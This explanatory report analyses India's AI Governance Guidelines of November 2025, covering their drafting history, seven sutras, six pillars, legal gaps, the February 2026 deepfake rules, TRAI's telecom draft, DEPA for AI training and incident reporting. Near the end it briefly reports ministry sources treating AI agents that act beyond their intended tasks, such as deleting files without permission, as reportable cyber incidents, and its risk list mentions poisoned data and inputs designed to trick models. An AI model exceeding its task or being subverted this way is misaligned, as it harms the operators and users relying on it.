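# India's AI Governance Guidelines: the six pillars, the action plan and the guidance for companies and regulators

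## What the guidelines are and how to read them

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommend how India should promote artificial intelligence and limit the harm it does. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, wrote them for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for AI and published them in November 2025. They cover subjects as varied as cheaper computing power for start-ups, training for police officers, liability, deepfakes and the reporting of harmful incidents. The Committee concluded that AI does not need a law of its own, at least for now.

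### How the text came about

The work began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group that included several ministries under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, the group was to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework", a title that suggests officials then had regulation in mind. A subcommittee did the drafting. It was formed on 9 November 2023, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation.

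MeitY published the subcommittee's draft on 6 January 2025 and took comments until 27 February. It received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. Sridhar (2025) remarked in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* that several of the draft's recommendations, if implemented, might depart from the "light-touch" approach that the government had been advocating.

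In July 2025 MeitY appointed a second body, the drafting committee (the Committee), to review the submissions and write the final text. Three of its eleven listed members, Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, had already sat on the subcommittee. The others include civil servants from MeitY and the telecoms department, a partner in the law firm Trilegal, and Kalika Bali, who appears in the guidelines as an adviser to IndiaAI and in Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) as a researcher at Microsoft. None of the eleven is listed as affiliated with a consumer or civil-rights organisation.

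The two drafting bodies shared terms of reference that favoured growth, which made them unlikely to propose a strict statute. The terms called for a framework that "promotes innovation and adoption" while mitigating risk, and for industry guidelines that would help "ease of doing business" and the competitiveness of Indian firms.

Sood unveiled the guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to the government's press release, though Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released AI governance guidelines*, gives 4 November. Readers disagreed about how much the text had changed since the January draft. A news report carried by LexisNexis, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), described a "significantly changed revision" in which the emphasis had shifted from minimising risk to innovation with guardrails. The law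 firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), saw the new text as building on the draft and putting it into operation. Both views have some merit, because the guidelines kept the January proposals for a coordinating body across ministries, a safety institute and a database of AI incidents, but not the principles at the front.

### Four parts, seven sutras, six pillars

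The guidelines have four parts. Part 1 contains the principles. Part 2, by far the longest, discusses the issues one at a time and ends each group with a box of recommendations. Part 3, the action plan, sorts tasks into short, medium and long term without giving dates, and maps existing agencies to their roles. Part 4 has two short lists of practical guidance, one for companies and one for regulators. Six annexures follow. Two of them cover the Indian laws that already apply to AI, and are important for working out what is compulsory.

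The seven principles are called sutras, after the Sanskrit word for a short aphorism: Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. They come from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. A member of both committees recalled in Mint that the choice was unanimous and that the drafters altered the wording slightly to fit other sectors. The third sutra shows the Committee's position most clearly. It puts responsible innovation before "cautionary restraint" when all other things are equal, but the Committee gave no rule for cases where they are not.

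The sutras give little practical direction on their own. The Committee makes its recommendations in Part 2, under six headings it calls pillars, with two in each of three domains: enablement, regulation and oversight.

| Pillar | Domain | Main addressee | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Enablement | IndiaAI Mission, ministries, sectoral regulators, state governments | 5 |
| Capacity building | Enablement | Public bodies that train citizens, officials and police | 4 |
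| Policy and regulation | Regulation | MeitY and other ministries, with the proposed AI Governance Group | 9 |
| Risk mitigation | Regulation | Government and sectoral regulators; companies through voluntary measures | 6 |
| Accountability | Oversight | MeitY and sectoral regulators; through them, developers and deployers | 7 |
| Institutions | Oversight | Central government, chiefly MeitY | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **34** |

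The numbers are counts of the items in the boxes. The third column involves some judgement, because most recommendations open with a verb ("Develop", "Review", "Increase") without naming an addressee, which has to be inferred from the surrounding text.

Items are best counted from the original guidelines, because summaries change the lists. The government's explainer, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), merges some items and drops others, leaving 30. One of those dropped is the proposal for an international committee of experts on authenticating content. The news report on LexisNexis calls the six pillars "six recommendations" but lists only five, omitting institutions. The word "pillar" can also cause confusion, because the IndiaAI Mission, the spending programme that funds subsidised computing and training, has seven pillars of its own. One of these, "Safe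 and Trusted AI", appears in the foreword to the guidelines but is not one of their six pillars.

### Why the Committee proposed no separate law

The Committee's approach is to govern how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. A bank that scores borrowers with a model answers to the Reserve Bank, and a broker that trades with one answers to the securities regulator. These sectoral regulators, each of which supervises one industry, keep their enforcement powers under the guidelines. The guidelines do not provide for a general AI regulator. The Committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy among ministries, and the government later set up a differently named body in its place.

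Four reasons for doing without a new statute run through the text, and they are not equally strong.

The first reason is that existing law already covers many of the harms. An annexure matches seven of them to statutes. The Committee cites the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, for impersonation by deepfake; the Consumer Protection Act for misleading claims about an AI product; and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act for training a model on personal data without consent. The second reason is that India's AI industry is young. The main aim "at this stage" is growth and wider use, and the Committee feared that burdensome rules would get in the way. The third is that principles and voluntary standards are easier to revise than an Act of Parliament when the technology keeps changing. The last reason is a shortage of evidence. The judgement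 that India needs no AI law rests on "the current assessment of risks", and the Committee admits that the country still has to collect data on what harm AI is doing there.

The last reason could also support the opposite conclusion, since a lack of data on harm doesn't show that the harm is small. The argument depends mostly on the first reason, and the Committee's own text contains much of the case against it. The guidelines say the Information Technology Act needs updating because its category of "intermediary", which covers everything from search engines to cyber cafes, fits poorly with systems that generate content themselves. The data protection law, which Parliament passed in August 2023, was not yet in force when the Committee wrote. For biased hiring tools, the annexure lists four statutes, on disability, transgender persons, wages, and Scheduled Castes and Tribes, but no general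 rule against discrimination by an employer's software. The Committee also makes its whole approach depend on timely and consistent enforcement, yet notes in the chapter on capacity building that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to oversee AI.

The Committee treated its judgement that existing law is enough as provisional. It called for an urgent review of the gaps, targeted amendments in the medium term, and new laws in the long term if risks made them necessary. A single AI act would not necessarily have done better, since the same regulators would have had to apply it. The Committee also surveyed thirteen other jurisdictions, from the European Union with its binding AI Act to Singapore with its voluntary schemes, but it based its case on India's circumstances in 2025 and did not argue that any of the foreign statutes had failed.

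Officials described the choice in similar terms. Ravindran told reporters that the title avoided the word "regulation" because the Committee did not want the text to look like something that "throttles AI adoption". S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, indicated that the government had no immediate plans for an AI law but would act quickly if an urgent need arose. By December 2026 the government was preparing to consult on an AI law.

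### What binds and what does not

The guidelines are non-binding advice from a committee to the government that appointed it. A company breaks no law by ignoring them. On 19 December 2025, the junior minister Jitin Prasada told Parliament that the guidelines are "principle-based and not prescriptive" and create no new statutory mechanisms, such as independent audits or appeals (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025).

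The headline of that release is harder to reconcile with the text. The guidelines don't forbid deploying a high-risk system or require approval first, and in Part 4 the Committee advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they judge them necessary. Any legal barrier to a high-risk system in India comes from the Information Technology Act, the data protection law or a sectoral regulator's rules, so the headline makes sense only as a statement about those laws and rules.

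The wording of the recommendations confuses readers. Some of the 34 begin with "Encourage", while others nearby include "Require human oversight", "Impose obligations" and "Mandate grievance redressal mechanisms". In all of these, the Committee is advising the government. It uses verbs such as "mandate" to recommend that the government create a duty, and "encourage" to recommend that it rely on persuasion. Companies have no additional obligations until a ministry or regulator with legal power acts on a recommendation to create them.

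The boxes are also blunter than the chapters they summarise, so it would be unwise to rely much on a single verb in them. "Require human oversight" in the box corresponds to the Committee's recommendation in the chapter for human checks "where appropriate". "Impose obligations" corresponds to a recommendation, a page earlier, for principles for attributing liability.

Incident reporting illustrates these layers. Under 2022 directions from CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, organisations must already report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. This duty is independent of the guidelines and covers AI systems built into, say, a cloud platform or a payments service. The Committee also proposes a national database of AI incidents, which would be the government's responsibility. Companies would contribute voluntarily, and the Committee wants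 them "encouraged" to report in confidence and without the threat of penalties. So a firm must tell CERT-In about a break-in to its AI system, but under this scheme it could choose whether to report that its recruitment software was marking down women.

Complaint channels for users are harder to classify because they appear in two places with different force. In Part 2 the Committee recommends that the government "mandate" them for AI systems, while in Part 4 it advises anyone who develops or deploys AI in India to create one. Online platforms already have duties to handle complaints under the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which the Press Information Bureau explainer lists among existing mechanisms. For a company that those rules do not cover, a complaint channel is good practice for now but may become a legal requirement.

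The two cases give a rough test of which items are binding. If the Committee names an Act, a set of rules or a regulator's direction already in force, the duty is binding, but it comes from that instrument and depends on its wording. If an item tells the government to create, amend or impose something, it is a proposal. The rest, including most of Part 4, is voluntary, except for Part 4's opening advice to comply with all Indian laws.

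The Committee expects sectoral regulators to turn some of the voluntary baseline measures into requirements as the industry matures. Tech Policy Press' critique, *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing*, describes the plan as focusing largely on industry self-regulation. That is a fair description of the starting point, but the critique covers less of how the Committee thought the plan could develop. AZB & Partners made the move towards requirements sound firmer than the Committee did. It told clients that MeitY "will follow up" with a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months, whereas the Committee had written that MeitY "may" publish one.

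## What the government and regulators are asked to do

The first three pillars contain 18 of the 34 recommendations, and nearly all of those 18 are tasks for public bodies. The Committee mostly wanted the government to expand its existing work on infrastructure and training, but it wanted changes to the law. The quickest change was on deepfakes, for which MeitY issued binding rules about three months after the guidelines appeared.

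### Infrastructure

The Committee recommended expanding access to computing power and data. The IndiaAI Mission already offered start-ups and researchers subsidised use of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI models. It also ran AIKosh, a platform where organisations share datasets and models while controlling who uses them. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list 38,231 GPUs, and 1,500 datasets and 217 models on AIKosh, as of 31 August 2025. By 15 February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's explainer, AIKosh held more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models. The explainer still listed "38,000+" GPUs, against a target of 100,000.

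The Committee wanted data that represent India's languages and communities, which a count of datasets measures only roughly. It put particular weight on evaluation datasets, standard collections that developers use to test models rather than train them. For example, a lender checking whether its credit model treats rural applicants unfairly needs reliable test records for both rural and urban borrowers. If every lender uses its own records, nobody can compare the results. The Committee also wanted computing power set aside for safety tests. To draw in more data, it proposed unspecified "market incentives" for contributors, standards for moving data between systems, and rules for sharing anonymised records.

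The Mission also helps to pay for Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. It chose four start-ups for the first phase. Support covers up to 25% of a start-up's compute costs, with 40% of that support given as a grant and 60% in exchange for shares, which the government receives. For example, a start-up with a compute bill of 100 crore rupees (one billion) could receive at most 25 crore, made up of a 10 crore grant and 15 crore in exchange for shares. It would have to find the other 75 crore elsewhere, so the scheme suits start-ups that can already raise capital.

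The Committee relied on digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared public systems for identity, payments and data exchange, to spread AI widely at low cost. A crop-advice service, for example, could identify farmers through Aadhaar and take payments through UPI instead of building both functions itself. The Committee also expected DPI to provide privacy and interoperability. That is plausible for data handling, but DPI does not make the crop advice more accurate.

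The chapter's most concrete proposals are for small firms: tax rebates on certified AI products, loans through the state-backed lenders SIDBI and Mudra, cheaper GPUs, and ready-made starter packs for trades such as textiles and food processing. None of these appears in the box of recommendations at the end. The rebate would require someone to certify the products, but the chapter does not specify who.

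### Capacity building

The Committee recommended regular courses and publicity campaigns to teach citizens what AI can do and where it is risky. It also recommended training officials and regulators to buy AI systems sensibly and oversee their use, and training police, cybercrime units and prosecutors to detect and investigate crimes committed with AI. Existing training programmes would extend further into vocational institutes and into India's mid-sized and smaller cities (officially tier-2 and tier-3).

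The government's education programmes support 500 PhD students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. The guidelines and the explainer three months later give the same numbers, which suggests that these are the size of the programme rather than a headcount. The explainer also lists 174 approved industrial training institutes and 570 data labs in smaller cities, which teach skills such as labelling data. It mentions a free introductory course, YUVA AI for All, but gives no enrolment figure.

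A government statement of July 2026 gave a much larger number. More than 1.137 million people had attended 6,650 workshops, or about 170 per workshop, as the news agency IANS reported in *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026). However, those workshops were about cyber security and can hardly be counted as AI training. None of these figures covers officials or police officers separately, although they have to enforce existing law.

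### Policy and regulation: the gaps in existing law

The most basic legal gap that the Committee wanted reviewed is in the Information Technology Act. Section 79 of the Act protects an intermediary from liability for what other people post if it does not initiate the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the content. A forum that hosts a user's defamatory post can rely on this immunity, but if a chatbot writes the defamatory sentence, it is hard to say which third party the content came from. The Committee thought that the immunity would not cover many systems that generate or modify content. It recommended amending the Act to define the roles and duties of developers, deployers and users, with liability graded by function and risk.

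MeitY's February 2026 rules dealt with a narrower problem. According to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, they clarify that a platform does not lose its immunity by removing synthetic content to comply, even if it uses automated tools. They also impose duties on intermediaries whose tools generate content, which implies that some generators are intermediaries. That does not settle whether Section 79 protects such a company when its own model produces the unlawful material. Rules made under an Act cannot change the Act's definitions, so the amendment the Committee wanted would have to come from Parliament.

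The Digital Personal Data Protection Act is built around consent and stated purposes, which makes it a poor fit for general-purpose models. The Act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, but a developer that copies millions of web pages can't easily tell who published what. The developer also can't state one purpose for a model that customers will use in thousands of ways. The Committee listed these problems without resolving them. It asked for a detailed review and suggested that a right to move one's data between services might be worth adding.

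On 14 November 2025, nine days after the launch of the guidelines, the government notified the rules that bring the Act into force. The rules set up the Data Protection Board at once but gave companies 18 months, until May 2027, to meet the main duties. The main consent duties, which are the Committee's remedy for training on personal data without permission, would therefore still not apply in December 2026. The rules include standards for the research exemption but do not answer the Committee's larger questions about AI training.

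A later proposal differed most from what the Committee suggested on copyright. Section 52 of the Copyright Act permits "fair dealing" for private or personal use, including research, but the Committee read it as excluding commercial use and research by organisations. On that reading, much AI training without a licence would be infringement. A separate committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) had been studying the subject since April 2025. The guidelines suggested that this committee consider an exception for text and data mining, along with protections for copyright holders. The exception would let developers copy works for computer analysis without permission.

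In a working paper of December 2025, the DPIIT committee rejected that exception and proposed a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and copyright holders could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties, at rates set by a government-appointed panel, to a central body that would distribute the money. The licence would require an amendment to the Copyright Act. Both models spare developers from negotiating with every author. Under the European Union's version of the exception, however, a newspaper can reserve its rights and keep its archive out of commercial training, but it earns nothing from those who copy lawfully. The industry association Nasscom dissented from the committee's proposal and favoured a mining exception with an opt-out.

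The Committee's most specific example is the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act of 1994, which bans clinics from finding out and disclosing the sex of a foetus because families have used the information to abort girls. The Committee warned that people could misuse AI models that read radiology images for the same purpose. The Act regulates clinics, equipment and medical staff, so it is harder to apply to software that anyone can run on a saved scan. The Committee proposed a review of the Act but did not suggest wording for an amendment. The review would be part of the general study of legal gaps that the action plan lists as a short-term task.

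### Deepfakes and the February 2026 rules

The Committee called deepfakes a growing menace that required immediate action, but it mostly proposed further study. It wanted an international committee of experts to develop standards for authenticating content and the proposed AI Governance Group to review Indian law. It discussed watermarks and C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, but warned that malicious users can bypass such markers and that tracing content can threaten privacy.

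MeitY published draft rules on synthetic content in October 2025, before the guidelines came out and without waiting for either group, so the guidelines deserve little credit for them. On 10 February 2026 it amended the Information Technology Rules of 2021, with effect from 20 February. The amendments cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video that a computer has created or altered to seem real and that people are likely to take for a real person or event. Routine good-faith editing is exempt.

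According to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026), a company that offers tools for making synthetic content must try to block unlawful material, including intimate images made without consent and false documents. It must label the rest and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identify the tool. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer before publishing it. The draft rules would have required a label covering 10% of the image, but the final rules require only a "prominent" label, as Singh (2026) noted in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*.

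Most AI-generated text falls outside the rules. The law firm JSA (2026) advised that written answers, summaries and code may not be covered unless they create a false document or electronic record. A chatbot's invented quotation from a politician would probably not need a label, but a cloned voice reading it aloud would. The minister Jitin Prasada still listed synthetic text among the threats when he described the rules to the lower house of Parliament, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

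The shorter deadline for removing content was the change that drew most attention. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to take down unlawful information after a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. For complaints about nudity or impersonation, the limit is two hours, down from 24. The three-hour limit also applies to content that has nothing to do with AI. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that authorities can order the removal of content that is illegal under any Indian law, including laws on public order. The changes that the government presents as a measure against deepfakes therefore also let authorities have other speech removed faster.

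Singh reported concerns that platforms would rely on automated removal and delete satire or political comment along with the deepfakes. The concern is reasonable, because a platform that breaks the rules can lose its Section 79 immunity, while it usually faces little consequence for deleting a lawful joke. Singh's article of August 2026 treats the shorter deadlines as a proposal, but they had applied since February. The government is also funding detection tools. IANS listed 13 approved responsible AI projects, including the deepfake detectors Saakshya and AI Vishleshak.

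### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product on a limited scale while a regulator relaxes some of its rules. The Committee proposed sandboxes for advanced AI, with "reasonable legal immunities" for participants. In exchange, the tests must produce evidence, and participants must publish what they tested, what guardrails they applied and what risks they observed. The action plan schedules pilots in high-risk fields for the medium term.

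The duty to publish is the best part of the proposal, because it would supply some of the missing Indian evidence about harm. The scope of the immunity is less clear. A regulator can usually waive its own rules, but it has no general power to suspend an Act of Parliament or cancel a patient's right to sue. If a hospital tested a diagnostic model in a sandbox and the model missed a tumour, the guidelines would not settle who compensates the patient. Firms may hesitate to publish their failures until they know how far the immunity extends.

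### Principles for regulators, and a first test in telecoms

Part 4 of the guidelines has six principles for ministries and sectoral regulators that write their own AI rules:

1. Support innovation and the spread of its benefits, while making sure that policy can address the risks.
2. Keep frameworks flexible, and review them periodically in the light of feedback.
3. Give priority to real and present harm, or to threats to life, livelihood or well-being.
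4. Avoid compliance-heavy requirements, such as mandatory approvals and licences, unless they are necessary.
5. Choose the least burdensome instrument that will achieve the aim, whether an industry code, a technical standard, an advisory or a binding rule.
6. Encourage techno-legal measures, which build legal requirements into the technology, where the underlying policy already exists.

The principles give regulators considerable discretion, especially because each regulator decides for itself what is "necessary". The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) provided a test of how regulators use that discretion when it published draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services on 30 October 2026. Its stated purpose was to ensure "consistent and responsible implementation" of the national guidelines in its sector, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible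 use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

Under the draft, each operator would need an AI policy approved by its board and a governance and safety committee, under a senior executive, to review its AI systems at least once a year. Operators would classify every system as high, medium or low risk. As an example, Kumar (2026) writes in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* that a system that manages network traffic could be high-risk because one wrong decision might cut off mobile service in a whole area, while a chatbot for routine queries might rank lower. Operators would be responsible for the results of all their systems, including those bought from suppliers.

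EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) described further duties. A designated officer would have to approve each system before use, and the company would have to complete validation, conformity and impact assessments before deploying or modifying it. The company would also record and investigate every AI incident, and keep separate central databases of incidents and user-reported harm. It would have to report to TRAI any incident in the top two of four severity levels. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* noted that the regulator had not yet defined the levels or set deadlines.

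TRAI can fairly claim to have followed some of the principles. Operators would approve systems internally, without needing the regulator's permission to launch them, and the risk classes allow lighter treatment of minor uses. The draft also addresses a threat to services people depend on. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, had raised this concern in September, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). He reasonably asked whether staff could quickly override a wrong automated decision, and whether service would continue if an AI-dependent function failed.

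The draft still does not seem light on compliance. Every system needs officer approval and an advance assessment, so the chatbot would go through the same steps as the traffic controller. If retraining a model counts as modifying it, a fraud filter that the operator retrains every week could need new assessments each time. The compulsory incident reports also go beyond the voluntary reporting that the Committee preferred, though the Committee expected regulators to make some measures stricter later. The draft requires companies to review their own policies and systems every year, whereas the Committee's second principle is about regulators reviewing their frameworks. The duties are mainly to set up committees, carry out assessments and keep records, with little sign of the techno-legal measures in the sixth principle.

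Operators might have to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cyber security and training, according to *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (Baburajan, 2026). TRAI did not estimate the cost, so it is difficult to judge whether it chose the least burdensome instrument. Limiting the advance assessments to high- and medium-risk systems would bring the draft closer to the Committee's advice without weakening control over the network. The consultation closed on 27 November 2026, and the draft sets no date for a final decision.

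## What companies are asked to do

Under Part 4 of the guidelines, anyone who develops or deploys AI in India should comply with Indian law, demonstrate that compliance when a regulator asks, adopt voluntary measures, create a complaint channel, publish transparency reports and explore techno-legal tools. The first two requests mostly repeat duties companies already have. The other four are voluntary, and the Committee explained them in its chapters on risk mitigation and accountability.

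### Assessing the risk

The Committee sorted the dangers of AI into six categories:

- malicious use, such as deepfakes, poisoned training data and inputs designed to trick a model
- bias and discrimination, as when inaccurate data cost someone a job
- transparency failures, such as building a system on personal data without consent
- systemic risks, meaning disruption of the AI value chain by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation
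- loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety
- threats to national security, including disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons.

The risk categories are more useful as a list of things to consider than as a classification. Disinformation falls under both malicious use and national security, and the example of a transparency failure is a privacy problem that disclosure alone would not fix. The categories also have no scale of likelihood or severity, so a hospital can learn from them that its triage software might be biased, but not whether the software counts as high-risk.

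The Committee was especially concerned about children and women. It warned that recommendation engines expose children to harmful content and prioritise engagement over their well-being, which could cause long-term harm to their mental development. It also said that women are the worst affected by deepfakes, including intimate images made without consent. It suggested that India could lead in building techno-legal protections for children. For companies, however, Part 4 only mentions the laws on offences against women, children and other vulnerable groups.

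A risk assessment and classification framework designed for India is supposed to provide the missing scale. The Committee wanted it to reflect evidence of harm in the country, which the proposed incidents database would help supply. But the action plan schedules the framework for the short term and a working database for the medium term, so the first version would lack most of that evidence. The guidelines include no draft of the framework, and it is unclear whether MeitY has written one since. Telecom operators can at least look at the three risk classes in TRAI's draft. Other companies could start with the risk taxonomy annexed to *AI Incident Reporting*, a proposal from CeRAI, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras.

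### Voluntary measures and the incentives to adopt them

The Committee uses "voluntary measures" to mean commitments that companies may adopt but regulators cannot enforce. An annexure lists four types: statements of principle, such as Nasscom's playbook for developers; technical standards; collective pledges, such as the G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI; and audits. The Committee wanted the measures to match the risk. A low-risk application might need only transparency reporting and a complaint channel, while a high-risk one in health or finance might need "additional safeguards", which the Committee did not specify.

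Technical standards offer the most detail. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists 26 published standards on AI and big data, with five more under development. All 26 carry the numbers of international ISO/IEC standards, which should suit exporters but does little to tailor safeguards to India, as the Committee wants. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) has also issued a voluntary Indian standard for rating the fairness of AI systems.

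The Committee proposed four incentives for companies that adopt such measures: access to regulatory sandboxes, public recognition through certificates or ratings, technical help such as toolkits, and venture capital. The government can arrange the first three. It is less clear how the fourth would work, because much venture capital is private money and the Committee did not explain who would direct it to responsible firms. Credible certificates also cost money. In the accountability chapter, "self-certification" involves auditors or standards bodies, so a small firm could not certify itself on its own.

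Because there were no legal penalties, the Committee relied on reputation and scrutiny. Competitors and civil society would report broken promises, and regulators and parliamentary committees would question companies about their efforts. Companies would also write their commitments into their terms of service, which may be the strongest of these mechanisms because customers might be able to enforce the terms as a contract.

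Some voluntary guidance could become harder for online platforms to refuse. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) describes draft rules under which a platform's compliance with MeitY's advisories, codes and guidelines could affect its legal immunity. The ministry took comments on the draft until 7 May 2026. Each of these documents would have to specify its legal basis. The November 2025 guidelines do not, so the rules would probably not cover them in their current form.

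Companies also need to know how to carry out the measures. IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Nasscom and a project of the UN human rights office called for a move from principles to practical implementation. Participants at their meeting discussed audits, impact assessments and accessible complaint channels. The guidelines had recommended much the same tools seven months earlier, which suggests that the difficulty was in using them.

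### Human oversight and its limits

The Committee wanted people to be able to review or override an AI system's output before it causes harm, at least at "critical decision points", a term it did not define. Such a point might be a bank's decision to refuse a loan or an electricity company's command to disconnect part of the grid.

The Committee accepted that human review does not work everywhere. In high-speed algorithmic trading, software can place many orders before a person has read the first. The Committee suggested circuit breakers instead, which automatically halt activity when, for example, losses pass a limit that people have set.

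Human review can also fail when decisions are made more slowly. A clerk who checks 300 recommendations a day from a system that is usually right may start approving them by habit. The Committee did not discuss this problem, though it recommended audit trails and regular testing, especially in critical sectors. If the audit trail records how often staff overrule the system, a company can at least see whether the review has any effect.

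### Techno-legal measures: the example of DEPA

Part 4 suggests techno-legal tools such as automated bias detection, privacy-enhancing technologies and machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. The Committee thought these tools suitable where the regulatory aim is clear and many people would benefit. Its main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing data with permission.

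DEPA began in finance. Under the Account Aggregator system, launched in 2021, a shopkeeper who wants a loan can let a lender see her bank statements. Her approval creates a digital record of the permission, called a consent token, and her bank then sends the data to the lender. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* describes a newer version in which the data go to a secure computing environment, called a "confidential clean room", instead of the lender's own computers. Both versions use technology to help enforce the shopkeeper's permission.

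Training a model may take millions of records, so asking each person for permission is much less practical. According to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026), DEPA for AI Training instead uses bulk data from which the provider has removed identifying details. The provider, such as a hospital or bank, and the developer make an electronic contract that software can read and enforce. The developer then brings its model into a secure environment and trains it there without receiving the raw records.

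The system also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise during the computation so that the result reveals little about any one person. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designers choose ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, which gives strong protection, and about 148 when ε is 5, which guarantees very little. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

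The Committee acknowledged that privacy technologies can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that DEPA for AI Training has a limited role after training. A developer could follow every step and still produce a credit model that treats women unfairly, because the system controls access to data, not the decisions later made with the model. The Committee therefore recommended using it alongside bias audits, transparency frameworks and sector-specific rules.

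MeitY's S. Krishnan unveiled a handbook on DEPA for AI Training on 30 October 2026. The ministry developed it with the iSPIRT Foundation, a think tank whose co-founder Sharad Sharma sat on the Committee. Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) reported that the framework would trace the origin, permissions and use of data throughout training. The framework is still a draft, and its estimate that it could generate $500 billion of AI-driven value by 2030 is best read as an ambition, since hospitals and banks have not yet shown how much data they will share.

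The switch to bulk data also weakens the link with consent that made DEPA attractive. The hospital signs the contract, and the patient may never see a consent request. The handbook warns that "simple anonymization" is not enough, because others may be able to re-identify people. If they can, the records may still count as personal data, and a developer could not assume that the technical safeguards had fulfilled its duties under the data protection law.

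### Reporting incidents and handling complaints

When an AI system causes harm, the Committee wanted companies to report it to a national database. It adopted the definition of an AI incident used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The guidelines' glossary is broader and includes malfunctions that only "potentially" cause harm. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse catches the error before giving it, the event counts only under the glossary's definition. The broader definition would be more useful, since near misses can expose a fault before anyone is hurt.

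The database would be federated. Sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies could keep local databases, and a central system would query them and collect their data. The central bank might hold reports on lending, for instance, and TRAI those on telecoms. This works only if everyone records incidents in the same form. In *A federated architecture for sector-led AI governance* (2026), Agarwal, a telecoms official who sat on the Committee, and Nene call the general problem "structured decentralisation". They find the gap between principle and practice particularly evident in incident reporting.

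The common form has advanced furthest. TEC's draft standard would have each report record the AI application, cause, location, sector and severity of harm, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. In April 2026 the Government of India (2026) notified TEC's standard for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure in the official gazette. In January, a white paper from Sood's office still described the database as something to be created, according to New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026), and there was no public sign by early December that it was operating.

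The Committee proposed confidential, penalty-free reporting but did not explain how it would work when a sectoral regulator runs the local database. That regulator would also enforce the law, and the guidelines do not specify whether it could use a voluntary report as evidence. Until that is clear, a company's lawyers may well advise against reporting.

The range of what is voluntary may also be shrinking. In September 2026, unnamed IT ministry sources said that when AI agents act beyond their intended tasks, this already counts as a cyber incident, which companies must report. They added that the ministry was tightening the rules on when companies must report and what their reports must contain, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). On that reading, a company must tell CERT-In if an agent deletes files without permission,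 even if no outsider has broken in.

The Committee said user complaints should go through a separate channel. It did not give a reason, but a person who complains wants the company to correct a decision, while policymakers want to find patterns across many cases. The Committee asked companies to make the channel easy to find, offer it in several languages, protect complainants from retaliation and use what they learn to improve the product. It set no deadline beyond a "reasonable" time.

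### Answering for harm

The Committee favoured graded liability, in which a company's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and the care it took. A developer that tested a medical model thoroughly and warned hospitals about its weaknesses should face less liability than one that did neither. This approach is fairer than blaming the same party every time, but its outcomes are harder to predict. The guidelines do not rank the three factors or specify how a court should combine them.

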